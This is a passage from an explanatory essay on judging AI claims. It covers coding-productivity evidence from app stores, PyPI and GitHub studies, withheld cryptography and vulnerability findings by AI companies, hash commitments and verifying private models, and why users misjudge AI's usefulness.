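Judge's argument, repeated today with his old charts, is therefore wrong about the App Store. The Information names AI coding tools as the likely cause of the rise, and the timing fits. But the 2025 total was still about a third below that of 2016, since a 48% fall followed by a 30% rise leaves about 68% of the original number (0.52 × 1.30).

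Even if AI caused the whole rise in new apps, the count doesn't show how much faster any developer works, because it depends on how many people publish as well as how many apps each person publishes. If AI lets people who have never programmed publish a first app, the total can double while professional developers work at the same speed.

Downloads grew more slowly than the supply of new apps. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by just 2% in the first half of the year.

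### Python packages, counted twice

In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) looked for a surge in new packages, or reusable pieces of code, on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. They work at Answer.AI, which builds AI tools, and say that such tools help in their experience. But they found no obvious increase in new packages, apart from a few spikes caused by spam and malware.

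Since anyone can upload a nearly empty package, Gallagher and Dimmendaal also counted how often people released updates to the most popular ones. Packages about AI stood out. Nine days later, the pair replaced the analysis with a revised one, in which the effect was much smaller.

| | Version of 3 March 2026 | Version of 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages examined | The 1,500 most downloaded | The 15,000 most downloaded |
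| Counting a package's first year | Scaled a partial calendar year up to twelve months | Counted the first twelve months after the first upload |
| Typical (median) releases a year for new AI packages, 2023 | About 55 | 20 |

Scaling up partial years can exaggerate release rates. If a package first appears in December and its author corrects it three times that month, the first method counts 36 releases a year. Scaling may not explain the whole drop, since Gallagher and Dimmendaal had found a similar pattern when they left out packages active for only a month or two. The revision changed several things at once, so a reader can't tell how much each change contributed.

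In the revised version, popular new packages about AI still had more releases in their first year than other popular packages, 21 to 26 against about ten. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors' money pays for more hours of work on AI packages. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The way the packages were chosen may also contribute to the difference. All of them were popular in December 2025, so a package from 2014 had eleven years to find users, while one from 2024 had to find them quickly. Frequent updates may help a package do that.

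In April they added a note that people had created over 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. Their statement that package creation showed no obvious increase was out of date within weeks. But the new figure covers only one month, earlier spikes in the registry were spam, and they want to see whether anyone maintains the new packages.

### From lines of code to releases

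Totals for a whole store or registry can't show what happens to a developer who starts using AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. They used Microsoft's confidential records or public traces, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads, to date each developer's first use of an AI tool.

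They then paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, because a partner from the same year might have been using AI in private. Economists call this method a matched event study. Suppose an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10, while her partner went from 4 to 5 over the same weeks of the previous year. The estimated effect for this pair is 150% − 25%, or 125%.

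The table shows average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Autocomplete" means early GitHub Copilot. A supervised agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works alone and submits a finished pull request.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | About +1,630% |
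| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | About +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | About +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | About +30% |

The last column adds up the other three. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no group of developers was observed making 180% more commits.

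These are also averages of percentages, which give a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 13%. The difference matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

People may take up a new tool just as they start a busy spell, which would make any tool look effective. To see how large this error might be, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed a short burst of activity and no lasting effect. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. Busy spells therefore can't explain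 most of the 109% gain from supervised agents.

The release figures are less reliable than those for commits. They cover only the minority of developers whose projects had put out a release shortly before adoption, and they include any release from a project the developer had worked on in the previous twelve weeks, even if someone else prepared it. The gain was 29% among users of Claude Code but close to zero among users of Codex. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this isn't a fair comparison of the products.

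### A bottleneck in numbers

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck. Somebody has to review code, test it and decide when to release it, and more code doesn't replace that work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, a producer needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, having plenty of either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25.

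A simplified version with only two inputs shows how much this matters. Let A be the amount of work that AI speeds up, H the human work that it doesn't, and Y the output:

Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The example assumes equal weights of 0.5 for simplicity. A, H and Y all start at 1.

Now AI raises A to 2.8, the 180% gain in commits, while H stays at 1. Since 2.8⁻³ is about 0.046, the bracket comes to 0.023 + 0.5 = 0.523, and Y is 0.523^(−1/3), or about 1.24, a 24% rise in output. If A grew without limit, its term would vanish and Y would approach 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so with H still at 1, no amount of AI could raise output by more than 26%. Extra human work would raise output much more. With A at 2.8, increasing H by half would raise Y from 1.24 to about 1.80.

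The model in the paper has six stages, from lines of code to releases, and each stage combines the output of the one before with human work. The best-fitting weights are about 0.75 for the earlier stage and 0.25 for the human work. If G is output at one stage as a multiple of its old level, the next stage's multiple is

(0.75G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives the predictions below.

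| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The good fit is weak evidence that the model is right, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match these same five measurements. The model also assumes that human work stays fixed at every later stage, but a developer who spends less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. AI's wordier code would also make the first gain look too large.

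With these weights, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, but supervised agents raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools automate more of those stages.

Other evidence also points to a bottleneck after coding. An O'Reilly article cites data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Activity on the service rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput on the main version of its software fell by 7%. The 59% figure covers all teams together, so a few very busy teams might account for part of the contrast. The article also cites Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. She said in June 2026 that writing code now rarely slows her team down, but that checking, review and security do.

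### More apps, but no more use

Counts of new releases don't show whether people use the software, so Demirer and colleagues counted new software in four stores and, for the three with suitable data, also measured how much people used it in its first three months. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. These counts come from a different company than Sensor Tower, but the two sources agree quite well. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google's Play Store began a modest recovery after a long decline. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

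Total use of the new software did not rise in any of the three stores. For iPhone apps, Demirer and colleagues had to use the number of ratings instead of downloads. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues take this to rule out the possibility that the extra apps suit people's tastes better. That seems too strong. If the number of apps rises by 84%, as it did in the first quarter of 2026, while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by about 23%. More people could then be finding an app that suits them, even if total use stays flat because their time for apps is limited.

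Flat use also does not prove that the new apps are bad. Demirer and colleagues note that good apps may be hard to find among so many, and that agents had been available for barely a year.

### A company that set out to double its output

Public counts leave out most of the software that companies write for their own customers and staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a mid-sized company that sells a customer support platform. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

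From January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In early 2025 an active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise happened across the whole company, whether or not a developer used AI. The researchers therefore compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests.

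The effect of adopting AI is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. Different methods put the average effect between about 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero. The gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in those begun before 2022, though the 12% gain was not statistically clear. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first trial, which found a slowdown in large, established projects.

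The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though the target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. AI's longer code could have contributed to the increase in size. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, but reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that share can also stay low because fewer people are looking for faults. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

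The company had run into the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe. Each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests, and the company kept up mainly by having software do more of the checking. The company has removed a real obstacle if the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, but otherwise some of the faults they miss will appear later. The number of pull requests would be the same in either case.

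It is also unclear why the gains grew over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she first used AI and kept growing as she used it more. Practice could explain that growth, but the models were improving over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues lean towards better models as the explanation. They found that the effect rose sharply among early adopters of Claude Code after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, but not among early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change.

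He and colleagues published their analysis code but could not publish the company's data, so outsiders can check their reasoning but can't rerun the study. They could rerun Gallagher and Dimmendaal's.

### Why none of these counts is value

| Count | What it measures | How it can rise without more value |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text added, changed or deleted | AI writes longer code for the same job |
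| Commits | Saved sets of changes | Developers save their work more often |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted to a project | Developers split their work |
| Releases | Versions offered to users | A project publishes small updates more often |
| New apps or packages | First appearances in a store or registry | People upload copies, experiments or spam |
| Downloads and ratings | Signs that people tried something | Users try an app and abandon it |

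A steady share of reverts doesn't show that the changes are valuable either, because nobody needs to revert a useless change that does no harm.

The value of software is its benefit to users minus the cost of making and maintaining it. Correcting the weekday shown in a popular calendar app might take one line, one commit and one pull request, and it would add nothing to the count of new apps. Such counts also leave out costs. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company was therefore paying more than ten times as much for the tool per pull request, which may still be good value, but only if the extra changes were worth making.

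Judge said that if AI worked as advertised, there should be 10,000 Tetris clones on the games store Steam. If they had appeared, his charts would have risen sharply, but people who wanted to play Tetris would have gained little.

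## Unreleased models and withheld results

Outsiders can't inspect a result that a company keeps secret or try a model that it hasn't released. Suppose the company with the calendar model announces that a newer, private model has found a dangerous security hole in a popular calendar program. The company will describe the hole only after the program's developers have fixed it. The delay is sensible because a description could help an attacker, but until then outsiders have only the company's word for the claim.

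A reader can ask what each witness saw, whether the witness is competent to judge it, and what the witness gains from being believed. A witness who does well on one of these questions often does badly on another. The company's engineers have seen the most but also gain the most from being believed, while a sceptical professor with no stake in the company may have seen nothing.

### Two announcements about cryptography

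On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these methods, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Outsiders could check the proofs in Lean even though they couldn't use the model.

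Lean can confirm that a theorem about an attack is true, but judging whether the attack matters in practice takes experts. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its view the same day. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) concludes that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation against the US standards than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The panel expects someone to improve the attack, but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST, which issued the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in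 the standards.

CIRG had to take Anthropic's word on one point, that it had found no better attack on several other kinds of lattice system. CIRG counts this as part of the evidence that those systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Claude tried, as with the critic's fifty failed repairs. CIRG asks AI companies to report "what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort" they spent on each.

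On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies had told the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

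| | Lattice papers, 30 November | Joint statement, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies published | Four papers, with proofs that Lean can check | A short statement |
| Systems affected | Named | Withheld |
| Who could assess the results | Anyone with the expertise | The companies, and governments they or their partners briefed |
| What outsiders take on trust | How Claude found the results, and what else it tried | That the weaknesses exist, how serious they are, and how much of the work the models did |

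The last entry in the table is easy to overlook. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the weaknesses as "found by unreleased AI models". The companies' statement says researchers found them "while testing unreleased models". The models may have done nearly all the work, but the statement doesn't say so. It also doesn't say whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, each result would help to confirm the other.

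### Weighing the witnesses

Government agencies spoke before the companies did. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred journalists to the NSA when asked who had made the discovery. The companies later said that the NSA's warning had referred to their findings, which connects Whitehouse's words to their joint statement.

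| Witness | What they had seen | Competence | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own results | Researchers who test models on cryptography | Attention, customers and investors |
| NSA | What the companies reported to the US government | The US agency for codebreaking and for protecting secret networks | A faster move to the new standards |
| NCSC | What its US partner shared through classified channels | Britain's technical authority on cyber security | Organisations that take its deadlines seriously |
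| CIRG | The lattice papers, which have nothing to do with the withheld weaknesses | Cryptographers | Investment in their field, which they recommend |

CIRG is the easiest of these sources to check, but its assessment doesn't support the joint statement because it covers different results. A headline like "experts assess AI's cryptography findings" could easily lead readers to confuse the two sets of results.

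The NSA's and the NCSC's confirmations may not be independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the discovery is real, and thinks the NSA is ten times as likely to confirm a real discovery as a mistaken one. The NSA's confirmation raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. If the NCSC's own specialists then studied the mathematics and are just as reliable, their confirmation raises the odds to 100 to 1, or 99%. But if the NCSC relied on the NSA's judgment, the odds stay at 10 to 1. Whitehouse's use of "valid" suggests somebody had checked the work, but Martin doesn't say who.

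All of these witnesses have something to gain from being believed. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) includes a photograph of its executives at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, after the sale. News that its private models can help find flaws in the internet's cryptography might please investors. But it might also bring stricter regulation, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. Whitehouse also used the discovery, saying it should end any idea that Britain's deadlines for new encryption were optional. These interests don't make the testimony false, but they are a reason to want more evidence.

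The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements if those actions take substantial effort. Both say they have moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to take on that much work if the weakness didn't exist. Outsiders will be able to check part of the switch, because anyone who connects to a website can see what encryption it offers.

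A company can sometimes prove a secret ability by publishing something that would be very hard to produce without it. Frank Nelson Cole's audience could check his two factors without learning how he had found them. The joint statement contains no such demonstration. The companies may have had good reasons to omit one, since it could identify the algorithm, and a weakness that poses no immediate threat may be too expensive to demonstrate.

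According to Martin, in the two weeks before the lattice papers came out, people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a result, called it "very significant" but said it did not concern RSA. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk misread the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had written that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and people repeated this prediction as if it were a report.

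Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that even a real mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break any encryption in use. But Aaronson's prediction was partly right, because the companies did have unpublished discoveries. Someone who dismissed those discoveries along with the false claim about RSA would also have been wrong.

### A public ledger of secret flaws

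Anthropic takes an approach between full publication and secrecy for ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and lists its findings in a public ledger. An entry shows almost nothing before Anthropic tells the project's maintainers (the people who look after the code) about the flaw. Anthropic adds details as the flaw moves towards repair.

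The ledger was disputed in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the small number of repairs "a staggering failure". The German site KIberblick then compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026), which found the individual figures correct but disagreed with some of VulnCheck's conclusions. The table uses figures from both articles, as of 2 November, and the count of 4,866 from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

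| Figure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 findings | Anthropic has recorded this many possible flaws | How many are real |
| 6,376 findings reviewed by outside security firms, 94.2% of them valid | Most of the reviewed findings are real flaws | The 83% that these firms have not reviewed |
| 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | Anthropic has described these to people who could repair them | Whether those people agree that they are flaws |
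| 217 marked fixed | The ledger records at least this many repairs | How many real flaws still await repair |
| 629 patched after a report | Maintainers released a repair after Anthropic wrote to them | Whether the report prompted the repair |

These figures give very different repair rates. The 217 findings marked fixed are 0.6% of all findings but 4% of the roughly 5,080 that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. Using the 629 patches instead of the 217 raises the second rate to 12%. The 0.6% rate is a poor measure of whether the flaws are real, because maintainers can't act on reports they haven't received.

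The figure of 94.2% is equally easy to misuse. It means about 6,006 findings are valid. The valid share of the whole list could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed finding is false, to 99%, if every one is valid. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the reviewed findings don't show where, because reviewers may have started with the most convincing ones.

The software project curl provides limited evidence about how many unreviewed findings are valid. Anthropic now also offers a scanner that can send unreviewed reports to projects that want them. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet judged nine. That is six valid reports out of the 25 judged, far below 94%. KIberblick could not see the LinkedIn post behind these numbers, and one project is a small sample. The seriousness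 of the flaws is also in doubt. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

VulnCheck suspects that the 94.2% rate is too high because the ledger also lists 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,650 duplicates. If all 419 withdrawn findings had passed review, and Anthropic had not corrected for them, the true rate would be about 88%. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's definition counts duplicates as valid. This is reasonable because a flaw that someone else has also found is probably real, but a duplicate is weaker evidence that Anthropic's model finds flaws others would miss.

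The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. That is plausible, but VulnCheck also says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some of the rise may come from duplicates being recorded late.

Checking the findings takes people much longer than producing them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Reports to maintainers did increase. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives the dashboard's total on 22 May as 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and by 2 November it had risen to 5,087 in 680 projects. But after 8 September, the ledger gained nearly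 12,000 findings, and only 15 more were marked as fixed. These figures support the complaint that Anthropic finds possible flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, but not the conclusion that the flaws are imaginary.

### Are such announcements advertising?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it had found thousands of additional serious flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity was surprised by how little evidence came with the claim and wondered whether it was an "overhyped marketing campaign". The suspicion was fair in April, because a company that announces a model most people can't use gets publicity with little risk that customers will try it and be disappointed.

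Better evidence was available by November. Garrity himself had found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, which is more than twice the number marked fixed in the ledger. Those entries make up only about 0.5% of the flaws catalogued this year, and Garrity knew of just two that attackers had used. That low count is hard to interpret, because the purpose of finding flaws early is to repair them before anyone attacks.

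Garrity accepts that AI is an effective tool for finding flaws and mostly disputes the scale of the claims. KIberblick replies that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and that VulnCheck's critique ends by promoting its own products. KIberblick itself runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, and its article mentions that maintainers have fixed 80% of what the search found. All three parties had something to promote, but readers can still check the figures against the public records.

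An announcement can be advertising and still be true. It is easier to trust if the company also publishes figures that reflect badly on itself, as Anthropic did with the withdrawn findings, and gives a date by which outsiders can see more. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Some serious flaws had already passed the old deadline without being published. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days and promised to publish the reports after that. If the reports appear and describe real flaws, Anthropic's claims about the flaws still unpublished deserve more trust.

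### What a hash can prove

Anthropic's ledger contains many findings that outsiders can't read yet. Each has a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Anthropic uses a standard method called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into 512 bits, or 128 characters in the usual notation. Publishing the hash first and the text later is called a hash commitment. For a flaw in the calendar program, it would work like this:

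1. The company writes a description of the flaw and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole text and publishes only the hash. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text.
3. An outsider saves a dated copy of the hash.
4. After the repair, the company publishes the text, including the random string. Anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the saved copy.

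If the two hashes match, the text existed by the date of the saved copy. The company can't have rewritten it afterwards, because changing even a comma produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Without the random string, an outsider who suspected the text was one of a thousand possible descriptions could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matched.

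A matching hash doesn't show that the text is true, since the company could commit to a description of a flaw that doesn't exist. It also doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. A match can mislead if the company makes many commitments and opens only the ones that turned out to be right. For example, someone who publishes one hash for "the price will rise" and another for "the price will fall" can later open the correct one and appear to have predicted the change. A public list of every commitment makes this harder, because readers can see how many remain unopened.

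Anthropic explains on the dashboard that the "Date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it calculated or first listed the hash. If an entry is dated 1 March but its hash first appeared in public on 22 May, the hash proves only that the text existed by 22 May. Readers have to trust Anthropic for the earlier date.

This matters when two parties find the same flaw. VulnCheck noticed several entries for which a fix seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. It compared them to a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. If an outsider had saved Anthropic's hash before the fix came out, the hash would show that Anthropic had not copied the finding from the fix, which a date from Anthropic's own records can't show.

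The joint statement on cryptography contains no hash of the companies' unpublished papers. By publishing one on 5 December, the companies could have let outsiders confirm later that the papers existed by that day, without revealing anything about the methods. Outsiders would still have had to take the companies' word that the papers were correct.

### Evaluators whom companies admit

Companies can also show outsiders what they withhold from the public. First Proof accepts only public models, so a company that wants an outside opinion on a private model has to arrange one itself, and it usually decides who gets access and on what terms. The value of the opinion depends partly on those terms.

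CIRG's 2026 work on the lattice papers involved unpublished results. Anthropic showed the results to several panel members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so it chose who saw them first and when. The assessment is more than an endorsement, though, because the panel made its own estimate of the attack's cost, with help from AI models, and asked for information that AI companies don't routinely give. The assessment mentions no conditions on what members could publish. The papers are now public, so other cryptographers can check whether the panel judged them fairly.

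CIRG checked the mathematics but did not report testing the model. Its findings therefore support the claim that Claude's results are sound, but not claims about how often Claude produces such results or how much help it had.

Testing a private model raises further problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how one country could test another's AI. The evaluator must get the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. The same problems arise when an evaluator tests a company's model. For example, the version of OpenAI's o3 that was tested differed from the one that was released. An evaluator with only a few days may also miss an ability that the company's own staff spent months learning to elicit.

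A report on a private model needs the same details as any other test result, such as the version and the budget. It should also include who paid, whether the evaluator saw full logs, and whether the company could delay or change the text. If an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish, readers might never see the unfavourable reports, even if the evaluator is honest.

Signing results digitally could remove some of the need for trust. The evaluator would put the score, the test settings and a hash of the model's files into one document and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the evaluator had issued the document and that nobody had altered it. A company could not then improve the score or attach it to a different model without creating a mismatch.

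The public can't calculate the hash of a model that runs only on the company's computers, so someone else would have to confirm that the released model is the one that was tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this with a sealed area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved, but they warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a determined government.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already run commercially, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. One threat he considers is a company that lies about which model it is running. A test result could then carry a genuine signature even though the wrong model was tested.

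Companies' written promises give outsiders little to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Stelling and colleagues caution that what companies do may differ from their written policies. A company might admit more evaluators than it has promised to, but it could also stop admitting the extra ones without breaking any promise.

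## Personal use and self-reports

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Many people who have done so think nobody should judge a model without using it. Others reply that personal use is a poor guide, because AI can make people feel productive whether or not they are.

Willison (2023) quotes the writer Danilo Campos's argument for the first view. Saying "AI is useless", Campos wrote, "destroys all credibility with everyone whose lived experience" contradicts it. *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous* quotes another passage in which Campos, who was not defending AI companies, feared that lazy dismissals would help OpenAI become more dominant than Standard Oil had been.

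Campos is right about the word "useless", since one useful answer is enough to show that AI isn't useless. But most of the dispute is about how often AI helps and how much time it saves.

In a June 2025 essay, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, the programmer Thomas Ptacek drew partly on his own work for evidence. He had given GPT-4o the logs of a server that his team had been complaining about for months, and within seconds it identified corrupted storage data. He also discounted older experience, writing that anyone who had tried and failed to program with AI six months earlier was "not doing what most serious LLM-assisted coders are doing". Willison (2025) thought the essay's tone captured how experienced programmers feel when they try to convince others that language models are useful.

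### What a user can find out

Suppose a woman wrote a calendar program for her sports club and never published it. If she asks a model to fix a bug in it, the model can't have memorised the fix. She can also change the task, for example by asking for a calendar with a leap day every five years. A model that had only memorised the usual leap-year rule would probably get this wrong.

Someone who uses an AI system can try the current version, whereas published studies often describe older ones. One of the 16 developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models needed vastly less guidance, and that people who cited the result three months later would be mistaken. The developer also admitted to holding back tasks from the trial that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR reported this problem in its second trial,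 but the developer's account suggests that it also affected the first.

Users see failures that nobody would write a paper about. In Ludicity's angry blog post *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, the programmer Stefan Prandl describes an agent that spent five hours trying to fix errors in automated tests and failed.

By using AI systems, people also learn how much it helps to give better instructions, as embedding-shapes did by building a browser with one closely directed agent. Wittig and Mailach report that experience with AI tools was mostly associated with larger productivity gains in the few studies that discussed it. Practice could explain this, but people who gain little may also give up on the tools and never become experienced.

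Ptacek's six-month rule is reasonable if it applies to praise as well as failures. Ludicity objects that enthusiasts sounded exactly the same six months earlier, when by Ptacek's account people were using worse methods. If people are equally enthusiastic before and after an improvement, their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the improvement happened. Dismissing every failure as out of date or badly done also means that no failure can count against the claim.

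### Why users misjudge AI

METR's 2025 trial found that developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error outside programming. They ran three studies with 2,691 people, using simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. In one study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others were randomly assigned to do them with or without a chatbot.

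| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times about right, so almost all of the error was in their predictions for working with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people expected the whole task to take. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

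In another of the studies, more practice made the error worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The first group was also more inclined to believe that AI was faster on these tasks, although on average it wasn't.

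This is direct evidence against the idea that people must use AI to judge it well. However, the practice covered only two tasks, and every task in these studies took less than five minutes by hand. Writing a prompt is a much smaller share of the total time when the task is a week of programming.

Memory can distort a success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in half of 100 attempts, and the user later remembers 40 of the successes but only 20 of the failures. She will honestly report a success rate of 67%. A written list of every attempt prevents this error.

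The web developer Baldur Bjarnason thinks that such biases make personal tests nearly worthless. According to its summary, his 2025 essay *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk* compares trying out a chatbot with consulting a psychic. It refers to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see a vague statement that fits almost anyone as a precise description of themselves. His shorter follow-up, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, compares AI to medicines. It argues that one person's experience can't show the effect on a company or on society, because results vary from one use to the next and harms fall unevenly.

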